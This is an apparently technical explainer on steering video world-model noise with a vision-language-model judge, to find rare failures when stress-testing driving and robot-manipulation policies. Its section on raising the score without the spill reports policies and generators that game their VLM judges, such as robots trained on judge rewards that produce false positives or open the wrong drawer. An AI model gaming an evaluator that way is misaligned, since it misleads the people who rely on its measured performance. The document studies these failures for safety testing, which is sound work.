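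If a change to one patch of the table in frame 20 would raise the spill score, the shortcut makes the same change to the noise for that patch and frame. It ignores any effect of that noise on other patches and frames. This assumption can't be strictly true, because a network that treated every position separately could not draw a whole object such as a bag. But the search only needs a direction that is roughly right. Each round runs the complete model forward again, so a poor direction mostly wastes a round.

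The direct evidence for the assumption comes from images. Ahn and colleagues plotted a 500 × 500 section of $\mathbf{J}^\tau$ at ten points in the denoising process. The matrix looked close to the identity except near the end, where its coefficient is almost zero anyway. A heatmap of a small section is fairly weak evidence, since many off-diagonal entries, each too faint to see, could still add up.

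Their practical results are more persuasive. They trained a network to improve the initial noise, and treated the noise estimates as constants when calculating gradients. This removes $\mathbf{J}^\tau$ and leaves exactly $r^\tau\mathbf{I}$ for each step. Training converged faster than with the full gradient, and the images were sharper.

Seo and colleagues saw something similar with Ctrl-World, which is small enough for the full gradient to fit on an H100 with checkpointing. The shortcut raised the VLM's score as the search progressed, but the full gradient did not.

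This result is strange because the full gradient should be the exact slope, and the shortcut is only a crude approximation. Seo and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is that rounding errors over 50 steps may make the gradient inaccurate or shrink it to almost nothing. Clipping shortens long vectors but doesn't lengthen short ones, so a vanishing gradient would leave the noise almost unchanged. The second is a mismatch in precision, since the denoising network runs at lower precision than the VLM's gradient to save memory. They did not test either explanation, but both are consistent with the full gradient having worked in their toy experiment, which used a simulated car with 1,024 noise numbers and only five denoising steps.

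Vista has no full gradient to compare the shortcut against, but the average VLM score rose during the search, which shows that the shortcut points toward higher scores often enough to be useful. A higher score may not mean a more convincing accident.

### What a search costs

Let $K$ be the number of denoising steps, $t_d$ the time for one of them, and $t_v$ the time for the VLM to score a video. Seo and colleagues count the gradient calculation through the VLM as another $t_v$:

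| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| One nominal video | $K t_d + t_v$ |
| Best of $N$ random videos | $N(K t_d + t_v)$ |
| $N$ rounds of steering with the shortcut | $N(K t_d + 2t_v)$ |
| $N$ rounds of steering with the full gradient | $N(2K t_d + 2t_v)$ |

On an H100, generating one Vista video with $K = 50$ takes one to two minutes, and a 20-round search takes about 30 minutes. Nearly all of that time is spent generating video, so a round of steering takes little longer than a random sample. Seo and colleagues therefore compare the two methods using the same number of videos for each, which is reasonable but slightly favours steering.

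Random samples can run in parallel, an advantage the table doesn't show. Each round of a search depends on the previous one, so a search takes half an hour no matter how many machines are available. Extra machines help only when there are separate searches to run, such as one for each candidate action. On a single H100, finding the worst case for each of ten candidate paths would take about five hours, which is too slow to use while a car is driving.

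Distilled world models would need less compute for each video because they use fewer denoising steps. The shorter denoising chain might also make it practical to compute an accurate full gradient, as it was for Pu and Kong's four-step generators.

### Other ways to steer

A tester could instead retrain the generator to show more accidents. The usual target for this kind of fine-tuning is a tilted version of the original distribution $p$,

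$$p^*(\mathbf{o}) \propto p(\mathbf{o})\,\exp\!\big(C(\mathbf{o})/\lambda\big),$$

which makes high-scoring videos more common and keeps the original probabilities as a factor. A smaller $\lambda$ tilts it more. After training, each steered video costs no more than a nominal one. But every new target event needs its own training run, and Tang and colleagues add that fine-tuned models may not generalise beyond the prompts used in training. For stress-testing there is a further objection. If a retrained model shows a spill, the tester has to work out whether the original model would have allowed it, because the retraining may have taught the model to spill beans regardless of the action.

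Classifier guidance leaves the model unchanged but, at each denoising step, pushes the half-finished video in the direction that raises the judge's score. This needs only one pass through the denoising process, so it takes much less compute than 20 rounds. However, judges are trained on clean images and give unreliable gradients on noisy ones. A common workaround is to score the early estimate of the finished video, the bracketed term in the sampler formula, but this estimate can differ a lot from the final result. Seo and colleagues point out that small errors of this kind can push a video towards failures that contradict the robot's actions, and guidance produced many false alarms in their toy experiment. A noise search, by contrast, always runs the full sampler unmodified.

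Particle methods generate many videos in parallel. At intervals they discard the low-scoring unfinished videos and copy the high-scoring ones. They don't need a gradient, which helps when the judge is a commercial model that returns only text. However, they also have to judge unfinished videos, and they need enough videos in progress for a few to be heading towards the rare event. Copies of the same video will diverge only if the sampler adds fresh randomness. Seo and colleagues discuss these methods but don't test them; their comparisons are with random sampling and, in the toy experiment, classifier guidance.

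The fourth option is to train a separate network that proposes good noise. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, do this for distilled image generators. Their network $h_\phi$ takes a random draw $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ and outputs a change to it. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|h_\phi(\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\|^2 - C\big(f_\theta(\boldsymbol{\epsilon} + h_\phi(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}))\big)\right],$$

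where the first term penalises large changes to the noise and the second rewards high scores. Under some conditions on $h_\phi$, the first term approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered noise and ordinary noise, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Passing both through the same generator can't increase this divergence, so limiting it for the noise also limits it for the images. The trained network recovered much of the benefit of a full search in a single pass.

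This would suit a tester who wants to look for one event, such as a collision, in thousands of driving clips. It fits poorly with how Seo and colleagues use their method, because each scene gets a new text description. They still call it a promising direction, and expect the difficulty to be keeping the proposed noise typical in so many dimensions.

### How far the search can travel

The clipping rule keeps the search close to its starting point. Each step is at most one unit long, so 20 steps can move Vista's noise by at most about 20 units. (The twentieth step actually comes after the last video, so only 19 of them count.) Two independent random draws differ in every one of their $D$ numbers, and the typical distance between them is

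$$\sqrt{2D} = \sqrt{2 \times 921{,}600} \approx 1{,}358.$$

The search therefore moves at most 1.5 per cent of the distance between two ordinary samples. A move of 20 units, spread evenly over all the numbers in the noise, changes each by about 0.02, compared with their standard deviation of 1. Ctrl-World's ten steps move at most 10 units, and two ordinary samples of its noise are typically about 339 units apart.

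Such a small change can turn a clean placement into a spill partly because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Random draws are far apart because they differ a little in hundreds of thousands of directions, but along any one direction chosen in advance they vary by only about one unit. If the steps of a search all line up, the noise moves 20 units in a single direction, much further than random sampling would take it that way, even though the noise as a whole has barely changed. A search that ends close to its starting noise may therefore find a video that random sampling would not produce. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that noise vectors that are close together need not lead to similar distributions of images.

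The result also depends on where the search starts. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy diffusion model that generates points on a ring, and a score with many separate peaks. After 100 gradient steps, the points had gathered on local peaks instead of all reaching the highest one. In the coffee-bag task, a search that starts from a video of a wobbling bag may soon find a spill, while one that starts from a video of the bag landing flat may produce only slightly different flat landings in its ten rounds.

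Seo and colleagues accept this and describe their method as local refinement. A search that finds no bad outcome may have started in the wrong place. This also affects the min-max formula, because the inner maximum they compute can be lower than the true one. The outer step then favours actions with low computed maxima, some of which will be low only because the search failed. The more candidate actions there are, the more likely the outer step is to choose one whose maximum is low for this reason.

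One improvement is to search from several starting points. Seo and colleagues suggest combining best-of-$N$ sampling with gradient steps. For instance, a tester limited to 20 Vista videos could draw five at random and use the remaining 15 rounds to refine the one that comes closest to a collision.

A much longer search is less attractive. Eyring and colleagues stopped their image searches after at most 50 rounds because the noise with the highest score is likely to exploit a flaw in the judge. Seo and colleagues also report that the noise penalty works reliably only over moderate distances.

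### Long rollouts and fixed actions

Most manipulation tasks need a chain of one-second Ctrl-World segments, each with its own initial noise. Finding the worst outcome for the whole task would require adjusting all these noise vectors together. Seo and colleagues' current implementation adjusts them one at a time. It searches for the first segment's noise, keeps the resulting video fixed, and moves on to the second.

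This is much simpler, but it can miss accidents that take time to develop. A spill in the eighth second may require the gripper to catch the bag slightly off-centre in the third second. The VLM scores each five-frame segment as it is generated, and an off-centre grip with no beans on the table may score no higher than a good one, so the search may not favour it. The amount of computation also grows with the length of the task. If every segment gets ten rounds, a 15-second task takes 150 generated segments.

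The test is open loop, so the action sequence stays fixed. In the min-max formula, the actions come first and the noise second, so the search can choose noise to defeat the whole plan. The test can therefore count accidents against a policy that the policy would have avoided by reacting. It can also miss accidents that a reaction causes, for example when a car swerves away from a near miss and hits something else.

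How much this matters depends on how often the policy receives new images. In Seo and colleagues' robot trials, π0.5 carried out 16 actions before its next observation. It can't react to anything during those actions, so open-loop and closed-loop tests are equivalent over that span. They can differ greatly over a task lasting many seconds, and even a 2.5-second Vista clip is long enough for a driving policy to respond. If the car ahead brakes hard in the first half-second of the clip, a real policy has two seconds to slow down, but the test car follows its four fixed waypoints and hits the car ahead.

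## Using a vision-language model to recognise the bad outcome

The noise search needs a score for the target event and the gradient of that score, and Seo and colleagues get both from a VLM. They show it the generated video, ask a yes-or-no question such as whether the coffee beans have spilled, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. A tester can therefore switch from spills to collisions by changing the question, without training a new detector. However, the search follows the VLM's judgement even when the VLM is wrong, and VLMs still make many mistakes about robot videos.

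### From a question to a gradient

A VLM writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token $w$ it knows, it first computes a raw score $z_w$, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

The written answer is no use to the search, because it jumps from "no" to "yes" with nothing in between and so has no useful gradient. The probabilities change smoothly with the pixels. Seo and colleagues therefore define the score of a video $\mathbf{o}$ for a question $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ as

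$$C^{\text{sem}}(\mathbf{o};\boldsymbol{\ell}) = \log p(\text{yes}\mid\mathbf{o},\boldsymbol{\ell}) - \log p(\text{no}\mid\mathbf{o},\boldsymbol{\ell}).$$

If the VLM assigns "yes" a probability of 0.10 and "no" 0.90, the score is $\log(0.10/0.90)$, or about −2.2. If the beans start to scatter and the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20, the score rises to about +1.4. A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely.

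Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels in the subtraction:

$$C^{\text{sem}} = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}.$$

The gradient with respect to the two logits is therefore always +1 and −1, however confident the model is. With only two possible answers, the slope of the plain probability $p(\text{yes})$ with respect to the logit difference is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.001 when the model assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to nothing having spilled. Many searches start from such a video, and the clipping rule never lengthens a short update, so using the plain probability would hardly change the noise. With the log difference, raising $p(\text{yes})$ from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as a gain of 2.3, more than raising it from 50 to 80 per cent.

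That handles only the last step of the calculation. The gradient still has to pass back through the VLM to the frames, then through the decoder to the compressed video, and it can become tiny or misleading on the way.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities in much the same way, taking the log probability of the word "True" after a statement that the robot has completed its task. The paper compares this score with an older method that asks a VLM to write a progress figure for each of a set of shuffled frames. On 497 successful attempts, the token score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true order of the frames, against 0.32 for the written figures from the same Qwen model. The model evidently extracts more information from the video than its written figures reflect, but a test on successful attempts can't establish that it recognises failures.

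The score is less reliable as a probability. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a VLM to judge robot attempts from the logits of "true" and "false", then adjusted its output probabilities to match real success rates. The average mismatch was about 3 percentage points on a familiar type of robot, but about 15 on labs and robots outside the robot-specific training data. A noise search can tolerate this because it only needs the score to rise in the right direction. But a tester shouldn't read +1.4 as an 80 per cent chance that beans are on the table, let alone that the action will cause a spill.

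### Wording the question

Seo and colleagues write a separate question for each manipulation task. Four of the six are:

| Task | Question, in short | Answer that means failure |
|---|---|---|
| Put an open coffee bag in a container | Have beans spilled? | yes |
| Pour beans from a cup into a bowl | Have beans spilled on the table? | yes |
| Stack one block on another | Are the two blocks stacked? | no |
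| Take a knife from under a spoon on a plate | Is the spoon on the plate? | no |

For the last two, the sign of the score has to flip, so that the search maximises $\log p(\text{no}) - \log p(\text{yes})$. If the tester forgets this, the search looks for the best outcome instead of the worst and makes a bad action look safe. (Seo and colleagues did this on purpose in their toy experiment with a simulated car, to check that steering works in both directions.)

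Another problem with the stacking question is that the blocks start unstacked, so "no" is the correct answer for most of the task, even in a perfect attempt. Since Ctrl-World generates about a second of video at a time, a high failure score in an early segment may only mean that the robot hasn't finished. The spoon question avoids this problem because the spoon starts on the plate, so "no" indicates failure at any point.

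The driving questions are longer. They state that the frames come from a car's front camera, describe the relevant part of the scene, and explain what each answer means. For example, the question about the car ahead counts only a vehicle in the same lane. Such details help because VLMs can be sensitive to wording. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* that paraphrasing an instruction could turn a VLM's verdict on the same robot behaviour from failure to success. Formatting can also matter. TOPReward's results got substantially worse when Chen and colleagues put the question into the usual chat format. A sensible precaution would be to score the final video with several paraphrases of the question and distrust any failure that appears under only one of them.

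### Different models for roads and tables

Seo and colleagues use different models for driving and manipulation. In driving, the target event often depends on how things move relative to each other, and they found standard Qwen models less reliable at judging this. They therefore use a version of Qwen2.5-VL, with about seven billion parameters, that other researchers had fine-tuned on driving videos. They also use X-CLIP, a smaller model that doesn't answer questions.

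X-CLIP converts a video into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for a sentence. Training pulls the embeddings of matching videos and sentences together. For each event, Seo and colleagues write a positive description $\boldsymbol{\ell}_+$, such as a pedestrian crossing the road in front of the car, and a negative one $\boldsymbol{\ell}_-$, in which the pedestrian is there but doesn't cross. The score is the difference between two cosine similarities:

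$$C^{\text{sem}}(\mathbf{o}) = \cos\big(e(\mathbf{o}), e(\boldsymbol{\ell}_+)\big) - \cos\big(e(\mathbf{o}), e(\boldsymbol{\ell}_-)\big).$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Both sentences mention a pedestrian, a road and a car, so containing them adds little to a video's score. After the subtraction, the score should depend mainly on whether the pedestrian crosses. Some events have more than one negative description, for instance that no pedestrian is present.

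As a check, Seo and colleagues generated three videos from one scene, with a truck ahead getting closer, staying at the same distance or pulling away. Both models' scores distinguished the three correctly, which is encouraging, but the check covered only that scene.

For manipulation, the vision-language model is Qwen3-VL with about four billion parameters, which receives five frames from each of Ctrl-World's three cameras at once. It was much worse at detecting failures with a single camera, plausibly because the gripper or the bag can easily hide a spill from one side. X-CLIP was less effective on these scenes.

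All of these models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The gradient calculation requires the network's internal results, but commercial services return only text or, in some cases, token probabilities. Seo and colleagues therefore can't use proprietary models inside the search, although they acknowledge that recent ones are good at scene understanding.

### How often the judges are wrong

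In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) measured how much such a choice might reduce accuracy. They asked 13 models whether each of 2,197 robot attempts had succeeded. The attempts came from 14 public collections, mostly of real robots. Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.50.

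The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.75, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.65. The Qwen3-VL variant tested writes out its reasoning before answering, whereas Seo and colleagues use the one that answers directly, so its score may be slightly different. Still, the scores suggest that the size of the judge matters more than whether its weights are open. A larger open model would need more memory, though, and the search already has to fit a video generator and a gradient calculation onto the hardware.

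Accuracy depended heavily on what the judge had to see. The models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On precise assembly, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact, none scored above 0.60. Scattered beans or a car collision should therefore be among the easier cases, and a peg that stops just short of its hole among the hardest. But Ctrl-World's frames are small, so a single stray bean takes up very few pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points by cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome. Cropping has a well-defined gradient, so a tester could add it to the search.

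When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to answer "success". In one video, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple appears in no later frame, but Gemma's written reasoning described it as clearly visible in the bowl. Extra camera views don't always prevent such errors. In another video, the gripper seems to be holding some grapes from one angle, but two other views show them still on the table, and Gemma again answered "success". Navasardyan and colleagues took these examples from an informal reading of one model's errors, so they don't show how often such errors occur. *RoboReward* (2026) includes an equally obvious error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, which gave full marks for opening a drawer that had stayed shut.

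Fine-tuning does not always make a model a better judge. Five of the 13 models were specialist failure detectors, and all five scored below the general-purpose models they came from, though two did so only slightly. In RoboJev, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1 to 95.2 per cent on a familiar type of robot, but lowered it from 79.4 to 78.2 per cent on unfamiliar labs and robots. Generated video is unfamiliar to nearly any judge, so the fine-tuned driving model calls for some caution, even though it beat the standard one in Seo and colleagues' tests.

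### Raising the score without the spill

Random sampling finds a VLM judge's errors by chance, but a gradient search can move directly towards them. The gradient shows which small changes to the video would make the VLM more likely to answer "yes". Adding beans to the table would do this, but so might adding a patch of brown specks or a smear that the VLM misclassifies as beans, and nothing in the gradient inherently favours real beans. Raising a score without producing the outcome it is meant to measure is called reward hacking. In a stress test, it causes a false alarm about an action that may be safe.

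A noise search has some protection because it can't paint specks directly onto the frames. Every change has to pass through the video generator, which has learned what tables look like. But training a generator to raise a score can go wrong quickly. In one experiment, *CoRe* (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed, learned judge. The videos began to blur at around step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. With a second training objective to limit how far the generator changed, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, but a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through, the judge was scoring generated videos above real ones.

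The kind of damage depends on the score. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that scores for beauty lead to garish colours, while scores for matching a text description lead to deformed objects. The yes/no score and X-CLIP are both of the second type, so a tester should look for bags and cars that change shape. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), over-trained image generators also added people who weren't in the prompt, and an invented pedestrian would be an especially awkward artefact in a driving test.

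Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their search sometimes raises the score without meaningfully changing the video. They argue that a VLM resists this much better than a small detector trained for one task. The small detector is trained on few kinds of video and can respond unpredictably to others, whereas a VLM is trained on a vast range of images and, in their experience, tends to give high scores only when the event is clearly visible. They cite *RewardDance* (2025), in which ByteDance researchers found that their large VLM-based judges kept giving a wide spread of scores throughout training. A generator that exploits its judge tends to produce near-identical, high-scoring outputs, so the spread is encouraging but indirect evidence. Those judges were also trained specifically for scoring, unlike the off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL that Seo and colleagues use for robot manipulation.

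Robot training provides contrary evidence. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a robot to assemble a nut, using an off-the-shelf VLM's yes-or-no verdict as the reward. The robot learned to produce false positives, so its reward rose during training even though it never completed the task.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe a version that is harder to notice. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose judge of robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they used the simulator's record of success as the reward instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 24 per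 cent of trials after training with Robometer.

Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time, which made it look like a good judge before optimisation. But in most of those failures the robot achieved very little, and they were easy to spot. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Optimisation favoured wrong-drawer attempts because those attempts scored far above the useless ones they replaced.

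This suggests testing a spill detector on harmless videos that look a little like spills, rather than measuring its accuracy on ordinary videos. A search is likely to reach these near-spills first. The tester should collect examples, such as a bag that tilts without losing anything or beans visible through the bag's open top, and check that the VLM scores them well below real spills.

The training results do not apply directly to noise search, because training changes the generator or the policy itself, often over hundreds of steps, while Seo and colleagues take 10 or 20 small steps and leave the generator unchanged. They expect that adding more judges or video-quality measures to the score would help, since a trick would then have to work on all of them. *Video Generation Models* (2026), another survey, lists a related remedy from generator training, in which a VLM grades several aspects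 of a video separately instead of giving one overall score.

### Judges kept out of the search

The search selects videos for their high scores, so a high score can't also be evidence that the videos show what they should. Seo and colleagues therefore check their results with judges that the search doesn't use.

For driving, the main benchmark with an automatic judge is WorldModelBench. It gives each video up to 3 points for following the text description, up to 5 for obeying physics and up to 2 for common sense. The first score indicates whether the target event appears, and the other two indicate whether the video still looks reasonable. Seo and colleagues also ask Gemini to rate from 0 to 10 how well the video matches the description. They tell it to ignore blur, flicker and warping, so a clip in which one car melts into another could still score highly for showing a collision. Gemini's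 rating is therefore useful only alongside a separate measure of video quality.

For manipulation, people watch the videos and decide whether each one shows a failure. Seo and colleagues also report scores from Robometer, which estimates progress and success. *Robometer* (2026) reports better average failure detection than several alternatives, including GPT-5 mini. Seo and colleagues still treat human judgement as the main measure, because turning a continuous score into a success-or-failure verdict takes some prompt engineering.

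Navasardyan and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much a second automatic judge adds. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about 26 per cent of attempts and the small Qwen model on about 35 per cent, and shared errors made up 31 per cent of all the errors either made. Gemini therefore repeats roughly two in five of Qwen's mistakes and catches the rest. That is a worthwhile check, though weaker than it would be if the two models' errors were unrelated. The estimate also comes from ordinary videos, and Gemini could repeat more or fewer of Qwen's mistakes on videos from a search that has exploited a quirk of Qwen's.

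People aren't perfect judges of video either. When Chen collected 200 robot videos from public datasets, 65 were still ambiguous after human labelling. In some generated videos, nobody will be able to tell whether the beans spilled, which is a good reason to allow "unclear" as a third verdict.

### Failures that nobody names

A search for spilled beans optimises only for that outcome. If the same movement could also knock over the container, the score doesn't reward the search for finding that future. The gradient may even lead away from it if an upright container makes the spill easier to see.

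The questions put to the vision-language model can miss ordinary failures. In the knife-and-spoon task, Seo and colleagues count it as a failure if the spoon falls off the plate or the robot never picks up the knife. But they ask the model only about the spoon, so a robot that closes its gripper on empty air passes. Their collision question covers crashes between the test car and another vehicle visible in front. It doesn't mention the test car hitting a cyclist or a kerb, or being hit from behind by another car.

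A broader question, such as whether anything has gone wrong, would give the VLM much less information about what to look for, and VLMs already tend to answer "success" in uncertain cases. It would also mix the gradients of many different accidents.

The more reliable approach is to list the failures and search for each separately. Seo and colleagues' driving experiments use nine kinds of event, not all of them dangerous, and each would need its own half-hour search. A VLM could help write the list, but no search would target a failure missing from it.

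A tester can generate one batch of random rollouts and score it afterwards for many different events with little extra computation, because the rollouts aren't aimed at any particular failure. Someone watching the videos may also notice a problem that nobody had planned to look for.

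## Keeping the steered future plausible

A high VLM score suggests that there are beans on the table, but it doesn't show that an ordinary run of the world model could have put them there. The search starts from randomly drawn noise and deliberately changes it. After enough changes, the noise may no longer resemble anything that random sampling would produce. Seo and colleagues therefore add three penalties that keep the noise looking random. In tests on a simulated car whose possible failures they could work out independently, the search raised few false alarms with the penalties and many without them. But the penalties don't limit how unlikely a failure can be, so a "plausible" spill might happen one time in ten or one time in a billion.

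### Where random noise lies

Every number in the initial noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For all $D$ numbers together, the probability density is

$$p(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) = (2\pi)^{-D/2}\,e^{-\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|^2/2},$$

where $\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|$ is the length of the noise vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The density is highest where every entry is zero, yet a random draw almost never comes near that point. The square of each entry averages 1, so the squared length averages $D$. For the length to be close to zero, all 921,600 of Vista's entries would have to be tiny at once.

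With so many entries, the large and small ones balance out, and the length stays close to $\sqrt{D}$, which is 960 for Vista and 240 for Ctrl-World. The standard deviation is 0.71 for both, so nearly all random draws lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{D}$ from zero.

Information theorists call the region where nearly all draws fall the typical set. Formally, it contains the vectors whose log density, averaged over the entries, is within a small tolerance $\delta$ of its expected value:

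$$\left|-\frac{1}{D}\log p(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) - \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e)\right| \le \delta.$$

For normal noise, this simplifies to $\big|\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|^2/D - 1\big| \le 2\delta$, so the definition constrains only the length of the noise vector. A vector of 921,600 ones satisfies it because its length is exactly $\sqrt{D} = 960$, although it looks nothing like static. Seo and colleagues therefore use "typical" more broadly and require several other statistics of the noise to be close to their expected values.

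Typical noise matters because the denoising network was trained on almost nothing else, and its estimates can be badly wrong on other inputs. Tang and colleagues showed this by asking an image generator for a black duck, then searching for noise that made the picture brighter. After 50 gradient steps, the duck was white. In Seo and colleagues' driving videos, noise from the dense region near zero produced people who blurred or turned into vehicles. A stress test that ended in such a video would count the generator's failure against the car.

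### Three penalties and a projection

The plausibility term in the search is a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$C^{\text{pla}}(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) = \lambda_1 C^{\text{norm}} + \lambda_2 C^{\text{iso}} + \lambda_3 C^{\text{spec}}.$$

Each penalty is zero at best and negative otherwise, and the search maximises their sum together with the VLM's score. The first keeps the noise on the shell:

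$$C^{\text{norm}}(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) = -\big(\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\| - \sqrt{D}\big)^2.$$

The second checks isotropy, meaning that the noise has the same spread in every direction. The program shuffles the $D$ entries, cuts them into $m$ blocks of $k$ entries each, and calculates

$$\widehat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_i^{\top}, \qquad C^{\text{iso}}(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) = -\frac{1}{k}\big\|\widehat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}} - \mathbf{I}\big\|_F^2.$$

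The diagonal of $\widehat{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}}$ holds the average squared value at each position in a block, which should be 1. The other entries measure whether two positions tend to rise and fall together, and should be 0. The subscript $F$ means that the penalty sums the squared differences from these targets over all entries. On Vista, with $k = 192$ and $m = 4{,}800$, an ordinary draw has a penalty of about 0.04. The vector of ones, which passed the length check, has a penalty of 191.

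Shuffling has a side effect. It discards each number's position, so any rearrangement of an ordinary draw passes the first two checks. Someone could sort the numbers so that they rise smoothly from left to right across the frame, and neither penalty would change. The third penalty catches this. It splits the noise into spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to fine grain, and groups them into $B$ bins. Random static has about the same power at every frequency, a property called whiteness, so the penalty measures how much the average power $\hat{p}_b$ in each bin differs from the mean $\bar{p}$ over all bins:

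$$C^{\text{spec}}(\boldsymbol{\epsilon}) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\hat{p}_b - \bar{p}\big)^2.$$

The rescaling step in the search also helps control the length. Its tolerance of 3 is over four standard deviations, so it would leave more than 99.99 per cent of random draws unchanged.

Noise could pass all three checks without being random. The spectral check works on spatial slices, so the same static repeated in all 25 frames of a Vista clip could pass, though no random draw would look like that. A search that moves at most 20 units from a random start can't reach such noise, but it could introduce fainter patterns across frames.

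Seo and colleagues prove that the isotropy penalty is small for random noise when there are many more blocks than entries per block. Their Ctrl-World settings use 240 blocks of 240 entries, and by their formula ordinary random noise then has a penalty of about 1 instead of 0.04. The gradient will therefore keep pushing down on a penalty that was normal to begin with. The effect is probably minor, because they weight the term at only 0.1 on Ctrl-World, compared with 10 on Vista.

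### Are checks on the noise enough?

Tang and colleagues had already used shuffled blocks, mostly of two entries each. They used the mean and covariance of the blocks to compute upper bounds on the probability that random noise would deviate that much, and penalised noise for which these bounds were low. In their tests, this slowed the search slightly and kept the animals closer to the colours in the prompt. The benefit was smaller for scores of beauty or human preference, which conflict with the prompt less than brightness does.

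Later work concentrated on spatial patterns. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, combined checks on the distribution of the values with a check on their frequencies. They searched for more attractive animal pictures and graded the results with two scores that the search didn't use. Without a penalty, those two scores fell steadily as the target score rose. Their combined penalty gave better results than the penalties from ReNO and from Tang and colleagues at every stage of the search, which supports adding a spectral term.

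A strong enough gradient from the judge can still outweigh a penalty, since the search only maximises the combined score. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) therefore replaces the penalty with a hard constraint that keeps the search within a set of white-noise vectors. Seo and colleagues' rescaling imposes a hard constraint on the vector's length, but their method still relies on weighted penalties for isotropy and whiteness.

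*MIRA* raises a more basic objection to controlling the noise, which is that a tiny change in it can produce a very different picture. In its experiments, Tang and colleagues' penalised search ran for 50 rounds, and the pictures drifted further from the generator's normal output as the search went on. A search for dark images ended in almost solid black, without the white cat that the prompt asked for. *MIRA* instead penalises changes in the distribution of output images. On a standard measure of distance from the generator's normal output, it scored 0.063, compared with 0.281 for the noise-penalised search. The 100 participants in a study preferred *MIRA*'s pictures in 80 per cent of comparisons.

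Part of this objection doesn't apply to stress-testing, because the tester is looking for small changes in noise that turn a clean placement into a spill, as long as the new noise is still an ordinary draw. *MIRA*'s remedy would also work against the test, because it keeps the result close to the video the starting noise would have produced, which usually shows nothing going wrong. The measured drift is harder to dismiss, because it shows that noise can satisfy one set of checks fairly well and still lead to abnormal pictures, so somebody has to examine the output as well.

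### A car with unreliable steering

To examine the output properly, a tester needs to know which failures are possible, and nobody can list every way a real coffee bag might spill. Seo and colleagues therefore built a small world with known rules. Its only vehicle is a Dubins car, a textbook model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its position $(p_x, p_y)$ and heading $\theta$ change as follows:

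$$\begin{aligned} p_x' &= p_x + \Delta t\, v\cos\theta,\\ p_y' &= p_y + \Delta t\, v\sin\theta,\\ \theta' &= \theta + \Delta t\,\delta_t\, a_t. \end{aligned}$$

The speed $v$ is 1 metre per second, the time step $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds and $a_t$ is the steering command. The value of $\delta_t$ is normally 1, but at each step it has a 0.2 probability of being −1, which makes the car turn the wrong way. A failure occurs if the car enters a circle of radius 0.25 metres in the middle of the area.

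The world model is a small diffusion model trained on overhead pictures of the car from 4,000 random drives. It predicts one step at a time from 1,024 noise values. A second network estimates how far the car is from the circle, and the search minimises that estimate.

Each of the 5,000 test cases combined a starting state with a list of steering commands. A case was labelled as able to fail if the car entered the circle at least once in 10,000 simulations of the true rules. Each method then received only the first picture and the commands, and had to predict whether the car could enter the circle.

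A single nominal rollout and the best of ten raised few false alarms but often missed failures that were possible. Ten rounds of steering with the penalties detected most of the possible failures and still raised few false alarms. Classifier guidance and steering without the penalties both reported failures for many safe drives.

The lowest safety scores follow a similar pattern. With penalties, the worst imagined outcomes scored, on average, close to the worst outcomes of the true system. Classifier guidance and unpenalised steering produced much lower scores, for outcomes that the car could not reach. When Seo and colleagues searched for the safest outcome instead, the penalised version again stayed within the true limits, while the other two often exceeded them.

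They also measured how unusual the noise and the resulting pictures were:

| Method | Out-of-distribution score | Log-probability of the noise's length | Isotropy penalty | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
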